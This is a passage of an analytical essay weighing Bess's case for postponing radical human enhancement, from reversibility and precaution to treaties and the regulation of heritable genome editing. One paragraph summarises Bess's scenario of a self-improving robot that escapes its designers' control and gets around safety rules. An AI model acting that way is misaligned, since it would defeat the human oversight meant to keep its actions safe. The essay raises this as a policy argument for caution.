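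In *Why upgrading your brain could make you less human*, Bess (2017) warns that the more a technology becomes part of daily life, the harder it is to imagine living without it, and that deciding whether to opt out is even harder if everyone else is upgrading. He compares smartphones, which people use as much as before despite knowing that they harm attention and mood. As a remedy, he suggests that people imagine their lives with some of their basic gadgets and habits temporarily removed. This might help someone who has drifted into a habit, but the controller already knows what her life would be like without the treatment and keeps it for that reason.

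Reversibility may even make this problem worse. People will try something more readily if they believe they can stop, so reversible enhancements could spread faster than permanent ones and raise the standard of normal performance sooner. The freedom to upgrade at will, which Bess likes about epigenetics, would also speed up the upgrade cycles he fears.

A preference for reversible changes still protects people well against hidden medical dangers, though it does little to protect them from competition. If doctors discovered after ten years that the memory treatment caused strokes, every controller would have a reason to stop at the same time, and none would fall behind the others.

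### Postponing the extreme

Bess wants society to postpone some enhancements. According to Messerly, he sorts enhancements into three levels. Low-level ones increase the abilities people have today. Mid-level ones go beyond any present human ability, but their users would still be recognisably human. High-level ones would turn their users into what transhumanists, who favour radical enhancement, call posthumans. Bess hopes to start with the low level and relax the limits on the other two as society adapts.

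One of Bess's reasons, in Messerly's account, is that a person could not radically expand her mind and remain herself. The old consciousness would end and a new kind of being would take its place. If this is right, being able to reverse the change would not help much, because the being deciding whether to reverse it would not be the person who chose it.

But people survive large mental changes when they come slowly. A woman of 40 thinks very differently from the child she was at four, and we don't say the child has died. Bess's own plan would allow enhancement in small steps over generations, so either gradual change preserves identity or his plan only delays the loss. The argument is stronger against a sudden transformation, but even then it is a better reason for someone to refuse the change herself than to forbid it to an adult who wants it.

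His other reasons concern everyone else. Posthumans might harm ordinary people, and Bess thinks creating them before we know far more about them would be "the height of folly and irresponsibility". He also fears that society could break apart if some people became posthuman. In his 2016 essay, he says that radical technologies could destabilise civilisation if they advanced too quickly. This is an argument for moving slowly, and it leaves open what should happen later.

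The danger to others is the best reason to wait, but it also makes it hard to decide when to stop waiting, because it is difficult to learn how posthumans would behave without creating any. Mid-level enhancement would provide some evidence, such as whether people with much better memories treat others worse. If Bess would not accept such evidence, his postponement would amount to a permanent ban.

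Messerly replies that humanity will almost certainly die out unless it transforms itself, so even huge gambles are justified. The rewards of enhancement may be uncertain, but he thinks the risks are no greater than those of doing little or nothing.

Whether this argument defeats a postponement depends on numbers that neither Bess nor Messerly gives. Suppose that radical enhancement carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe now and a 2 percent risk after 50 years of study, and that it would end all other threats to human survival. If those threats amount to 0.1 percent a year, waiting adds a risk of about 5 percent, for a total of roughly 7 percent, and it is safer to wait. If they amount to 1 percent a year, the total rises to about 41 percent and it is safer to go ahead now. Messerly's argument works only if the danger is large, near and something that enhancement would remove. He also accepts,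 on the transhumanists' behalf, that the present human species must die for something better to replace it, which anyone who shares Bess's view of identity would hardly regard as saving humanity.

### What precaution can justify

In *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI*, Bess applies the same caution to machines. He imagines a robot with human-level intelligence that looks for ways to improve itself. Each round of changes makes it better at the next, and within weeks its designers can neither understand nor control it. He argues that safety rules would not help, because a truly autonomous machine would be able to get around them and eventually would. He concludes that society should defer creating such machines "indefinitely", until it is "completely certain" that they would do no harm.

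Developers went ahead, and by late 2026 AI agents were doing long tasks with little supervision. Bess treats autonomy as all or nothing, but these systems act independently in some respects and remain under human control in others. That makes his dilemma less clear-cut, though it does not make the systems safe.

Bess's demand for complete certainty is a very strong form of the precautionary principle, the rule that a possible grave harm justifies holding back even before it is proven. Koplin, Gyngell and Savulescu (2019) examine several versions of the principle in *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* and accept that regulators need not wait for full proof of a danger. But a rule against every option that might cause serious harm would often rule out all options, including doing nothing. Messerly's warning about extinction raises this problem for Bess's position.

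Koplin and colleagues find other versions more plausible. Under one, people should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only when three conditions hold: the threat is plausible and serious, nobody can estimate the probabilities, and people care relatively little about the benefits they would give up. Bess and Messerly could agree on the first two. They disagree about the third, since Messerly thinks Bess "overestimates how good life is now". Messerly would add that the worst outcome of waiting is also extinction, in which case the rule supports neither side.

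Koplin and colleagues propose their own version, which gives special weight to keeping people above a decent level of well-being. They imagine a scale from 0, which is death, to 100, with a decent life at 80. A treatment has a 99 percent chance of raising a person to 100 and a 1 percent chance of killing her. For someone at 95, the average result is 99, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours the treatment. Under their rule, she should refuse because she already lives well and could die, but someone at 50 should accept the same gamble.

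They conclude that no plausible version of the precautionary principle rules out germline editing completely, and that precaution favours preventing grave disease over changing cosmetic traits. They were writing about health risks and set human enhancement aside, but their rule suits Bess's proposal better than a requirement of complete certainty. Healthy people who want an extreme enhancement would have to wait, while a patient with a fatal illness could accept a drastic and risky change as long as the danger fell on her alone.

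## Whether societies can steer: law, agreement and public debate

A rule that healthy people should wait for extreme enhancements is useful only if someone can enforce it, and Bess believes that societies have at least that much control over technology. In the 2016 Vox interview, which Afflictor excerpts, Sean Illing asked him if the biotechnology revolution was coming whether people wanted it or not. Bess agreed that it was, but he compared it to a river that people may be unable to stop but can channel in directions that suit their values.

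### The river and the treadmill

Bess argues against technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adapt, which he attributes to the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. In *Planet in Peril* (2022), a book about global dangers, Bess quotes Kurzweil's forecast that each new technology will remove one threat and create a worse one. For example, tiny robots will protect people from engineered viruses, and then artificial intelligence will have to protect people from the robots. Kurzweil concludes that society must keep its defensive technologies ahead of its destructive ones. Bess calls this a treadmill and says nobody has to step onto it.

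Bess, a historian, told Illing that most historians of technology think technology and society shape each other over time, which they call co-construction. *Planet in Peril* quotes one of them, David Nye, who points out that people make, own, oppose, use and interpret every technology, so electricity or the telephone developed differently in different cultures.

Bess uses the aeroplane as his example. The Wright brothers' first powered flight averaged 6.8 miles per hour, and four decades later a German jet fighter could exceed 540. Some writers in the 1950s extrapolated from this trend and predicted that ordinary passengers would cross oceans at hypersonic speed by 2000. Engineers did build the supersonic Concorde, but it cost too much to run. Airlines wanted cheap seats and efficient engines, and today's airliners are no faster than those of the 1960s.

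The example shows that not everything engineers can build will spread. It is weaker evidence that a society can choose its course. Law played a part, since the United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise, but much of the outcome came from airlines and passengers looking for a good price. Millions of separate choices can also produce a result that nobody wants, as with the air traffic controllers who all improve their memories. Bess says that the shaping of technology is complex and hard to predict. Co-construction therefore gives people a reason to try to steer, but whether they succeed depends on the means they have.

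### From national law to personal habits

Bess would ban the most dangerous categories of enhancement and have national governments regulate or distribute the rest. Postponing extreme modifications would also take international cooperation, and Messerly reports that Bess looks to arms control as a model for it.

Law needs some agreement about what it should protect. Bess told Kuryla that people should start working out now which human traits seem worth altering and which seem worth keeping. In *Technology Is Changing What It Means To Be Human*, a second interview with Illing, from 2018, he suggested that people begin with their own lives, looking back over the past year, and then the past five, and asking what had made them flourish. He thought society as a whole was badly equipped for this reflection, though the internet at least helps people who question new technologies find one another.

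In a 2017 essay on upgrading the brain, Bess gives individuals three pieces of advice. The first is to defend human dignity in how one thinks and talks. If someone says that Sara's upgrade was good but Alice still outperforms her, Bess thinks the speaker has begun to treat both women as products. The second is to keep reviewing the devices one already uses. The third is to choose enhancements for flourishing rather than for success over others. A buyer would ask which activities reliably satisfy her, what friendships she wants and how much room she leaves for solitude before asking what the product can do.

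This is sensible advice for someone whose job doesn't depend on her enhancement. Private habits can help the air traffic controller only if enough people turn them into public demands. Since 2008, for instance, American law has barred employers from using genetic information in hiring. A similar law could stop an employer from asking whether a worker has had a memory treatment, but it could not stop him from promoting the controllers who handle the most aircraft.

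### What the Montreal Protocol did

Bess cites the Montreal Protocol of 1987 as a hopeful precedent. The treaty targeted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. Kuryla quotes the book's explanation that "the sheer awfulness of a nightmare scenario" drove leaders to agree.

The original treaty required industrial countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century and gave developing countries ten more years. Members also had to restrict trade in the chemicals with countries that had not joined. Governments later replaced the cut with a complete phase-out and created a fund to help poorer countries pay for it.

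The treaty has worked very well. Its scientific advisory panel reported in 2022 that, under existing policies, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

The comparison between CFCs and enhancement fails in several ways. A small number of large companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could earn money from the substitutes. Enhancement could have many suppliers, from drug companies to fertility clinics, and someone who wants a better memory has no harmless substitute to buy. The bigger difference is that ozone damage was a side effect of refrigeration, so governments could stop the damage while people kept their refrigerators. Bess fears a person with far greater powers than anyone else, and those powers are what a customer for extreme enhancement would be buying.

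Cheating on the treaty is also easier to catch than illicit enhancement would be, because mountaintop instruments can measure banned chemicals in the air but can't detect an edited embryo or a pill. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell sharply. The episode does support Bess in one respect, because the treaty survived a black market.

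One part of the precedent does carry over. Companies were still developing the substitutes when governments signed the treaty, and the prospect of a ban gave them a reason to hurry. Rules on enhancement could work the same way. If regulators approved reversible treatments more readily than permanent ones, for example, companies would have a reason to invest in reversible ones.

### Arms control and a stronger United Nations

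Arms control may look like a closer match, since nuclear weapons, like enhancements, give an advantage to whoever has them. In his own summary of *Planet in Peril*, Bess points to the 1980s treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the United States and the Soviet Union, while still enemies, accepted limited inspections of each other's military sites and kept to common rules.

Bess also explains in the book why nuclear weapons are unusually easy to monitor. They require rare materials and large industrial plants, and they leave a radioactive trace. He expects synthetic biology, the design of new organisms, to spread through many laboratories around the world and to be much harder to control. Enhancement is not among the book's four dangers, which are climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and advanced AI. But a gene-editing laboratory looks far more like a synthetic biology laboratory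 than like a missile base, so his own analysis weakens the precedent he used in 2015.

By 2022 he was also less satisfied with arms control itself. In *The International Dimension* (2022), a chapter of the book, he writes that treaties on climate, weapons and disease have fallen far short of what the world needs because every nation still fends for itself. But another chapter, *Wise Governance for Nukes and Pandemics* (2022), still recommends agreements like those of the Cold War to hold back some military technologies, and quick regulation of synthetic biology within and between countries.

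Bess proposes a much stronger United Nations in the long run. The Security Council would have more members and no vetoes, votes would reflect each country's population and economic power, and the UN could impose sanctions on countries that broke the rules. National governments would keep most of their work, while the UN would coordinate global matters such as regulating dangerous technologies. He imagines a mature system by 2150 but calls the date speculative.

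*Planet in Peril* develops Bess's view of international control at length but does not apply it to human enhancement. Doing so would raise a problem of timing, because on his own forecast enhancement could arrive generations before the institutions that would govern it. For the other dangers, he responds to this delay by arguing that partial cooperation brings partial benefits immediately. For enhancement, too, the measures that matter soonest would have to come from national governments and the agreements they can reach now.

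### Heritable genome editing since 2018

Governments have already had to respond to one technology that Bess worries about. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first babies born from edited embryos. He had tried to make them immune to HIV, but nobody has shown that he succeeded. *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos* (Center for Genetics and Society, 2025) recounts scientists' objections that the technique was too new and that the change amounted to enhancement, and reports that He Jiankui served three years in prison.

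The World Health Organization (WHO) responded by setting up a committee of 18 experts, including Jamie Metzl, a technology writer and former US national security official. Metzl's *Our WHO Expert Committee Report on Human Genome Editing* describes the three documents the committee published in 2021: a position paper, a set of recommendations and a governance framework. The committee judged existing systems inadequate and called for stronger oversight at every level, with public education and engagement as a central part. The WHO can recommend these steps to governments but cannot enforce them. In a later post, Metzl writes that "far too little has happened" and that governance is advancing in small steps while the science moves much faster.

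Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports that three start-ups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, were considering embryo editing in 2025. Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, told NPR (2025) that she wanted to do the work openly and that the time was right to discuss it. The company closed in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders, and Tie started another, Origin Genomics. Stein's *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (2026) reports that by September Origin Genomics was testing its methods on cells and hoped to prove that the benefits of repairing disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Preventive says it does only pre-clinical research, according to NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies*. Metzl told NewsNation that trying to modify embryos for birth now would be "Nuremberg style human experimentation".

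These companies talk about preventing disease, but few couples need editing for that. Most carriers of a serious genetic disorder can rely on embryo screening, and editing would help only when every embryo would inherit the disorder. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which estimated that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States fit that description. Thousands of couples may be in that position in sub-Saharan Africa, where sickle cell disease is common.

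Opposite camps cite the lack of medical need for embryo editing. In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (2026), Devyn Smith and Tim Hunt give it as a reason to wait at least ten years. At a meeting of about 100 people in Berkeley in June 2025, the biologist Max Berry, co-founder of Nucleostream, argued that the real use of germline modification is enhancement because the medical benefit is so small. He said that nearly everyone in the room wanted "a smarter baby". If Berry is right about the market, a law that allowed editing only for disease would leave companies with few customers and a strong reason to push for broader permission.

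### Moratorium and law

In May 2025, three organisations that represent gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable human genome editing (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). They repeated the call that November in response to the new companies (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025). Their members have an interest in this, because a scandal over edited babies could damage public trust in the treatments they sell, though that doesn't make their safety concerns wrong. The moratorium has no legal force (BioNews, *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*) and is meant to guide legislators.

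Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026) reports that Japan's legislators passed a law in July 2026 that bans implanting an edited embryo in a human or animal womb, with penalties of up to ten years in prison, a fine of 10 million yen, or both. Basic research remains legal, but researchers must submit their plans to the government and wait 60 days, and officials can order changes or stop the work. This is close to Bess's recommendation to ban one dangerous category and regulate the rest, and it shows that a national parliament can put that approach into law.

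The American barrier is less secure because Congress has to keep renewing it. It rests on a clause that Congress first attached to a spending bill in 2015, which stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. NPR reported that some observers thought the Trump administration's dislike of regulation and support for IVF could lead to a change.

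Patents provide another check. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts licenses several of the main editing tools, and it told Undark that its licences prohibit any use in human germline modification. A company wanting to sell the procedure in a country where those patents apply would have to find other tools or risk a lawsuit.

Metzl's complaint is therefore more justified against international bodies than against national ones. In October 2026, the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson were still asking for standards backed by credible international oversight, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026).

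It is hard to say how much of the restraint since 2018 is due to rules, because the technique also has a serious unsolved problem. Editing may change some of an embryo's cells and miss others, and doctors can test only a few cells without destroying the embryo. Metzl thinks newer tools are making the technical obstacles more manageable, but Chemical & Engineering News reported, in coverage that ISCT lists from June 2026, that base editing in embryos fixed some mutations and created others. Most doctors would refuse to perform such a risky procedure even where no law prohibited it, so the rules will face a harder test if it becomes safe.

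### Who takes part in the debate

Bess wants the public to debate these choices before the technologies mature, and South Africa has started to do so. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) reports that the country's research ethics council included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 guidelines. The council withdrew the section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates objected and asked for wider consultation. A national dialogue in Pretoria followed in October 2026 and ended without a decision on whether to allow the practice.

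Debate affected policy in this case, since the objections led the council to remove the text. The participants also disagreed about how much power the state should have. Donrich Thaldar, a law professor, argued that the constitution's protection of reproductive choice should cover heritable editing, so that the government would have to justify any restriction. If courts accepted this view, a parliament could still restrict heritable editing, but it would need evidence of harm, whereas Bess would accept caution as a sufficient reason.

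Britain tried a more structured method in September 2022, when a citizens' jury of 21 people met for four days at the Wellcome Genome Campus near Cambridge. The jurors heard from experts and discussed whether the government should consider changing the law to allow embryo editing for serious genetic conditions. A majority said it should. Parliament has not followed their recommendation, and Wits University reports that no country has a law that explicitly permits heritable editing.

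All the jurors had personal experience of genetic conditions, so they knew what was at stake, but they were not a cross-section of the public. They were also not asked about enhancement. The jury is good evidence that people without scientific training can work through a difficult question in a few days, but little evidence of what the public would say to Max Berry's customers.

Others have tried to settle the underlying values first. In May 2025, the Global Observatory for Genome Editing, a network of scholars, called for a charter on emerging technologies and human dignity, according to Spiked Media's *Global Observatory for Genome Editing 2025* (2025). In 2022, the philosophers Yasemin Erden and Philip Brey presented ethics guidelines specifically for human enhancement in *Science*, drawing on SIENNA, an EU-funded research project. Erden and Brey ask researchers to consider well-being,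 autonomy, consent, equality, justice and social responsibility.

These values overlap heavily with Bess's ten factors, but the guidelines apply earlier. They are meant to get a research team to think about unequal access or pressure on users while it can still change the design, whereas Bess mostly asks what a person should do when an enhancement is on sale. Such guidelines do not bind anyone by themselves, although a funder could make them a condition of its grants.

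### Rivals and black markets

The blog Afflictor predicts that competition will defeat all such efforts. Rival states, companies and individuals will not reach a consensus, it argues. Some will push ahead for an advantage and others will copy them, especially since the equipment will be neither rare nor expensive. Embryo editing could become this accessible. A scientist who later co-founded Preventive estimated that the procedure might cost as little as a few thousand dollars, according to Undark, and companies could offer it in countries with looser laws.

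By Messerly's account, Bess admits that moratoriums would be hard to enforce and international cooperation hard to achieve, but he answers that controlling technologies that could ruin us is still worth the effort. He also denies that change requires consensus. In his summary of *Planet in Peril*, he points out that environmentalists in the 1960s faced powerful opponents and still changed how industry works, though less than they had hoped.

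Whether imperfect control is worth having depends on the harm. Suppose 10,000 couples a year would use an unsafe form of embryo editing if it were legal, and a ban reduces this to 200 who travel abroad. The ban would still spare 9,800 children a year the risk. It would also slow an upgrade race, because few parents would feel pressure to match 200 children scattered across a country. The same ban would be much less useful if a single case could cause the harm. If one posthuman could threaten everybody, as Bess fears, 200 would be nearly as bad as 10,000, and imperfect controls could at most delay the first one.

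The pressure to compete also varies with the technology. A government that edited embryos to produce cleverer soldiers or scientists would wait about 20 years for them to grow up, and most governments plan only as far as the next election or war. A drug that improved concentration would work within hours. Heritable editing also requires an IVF clinic, which a state can license and inspect, while a traveller can carry pills in a pocket. Bess's case for steering is therefore stronger for changes to embryos, and for implants that need a surgeon, than for the drugs that healthy people already take.
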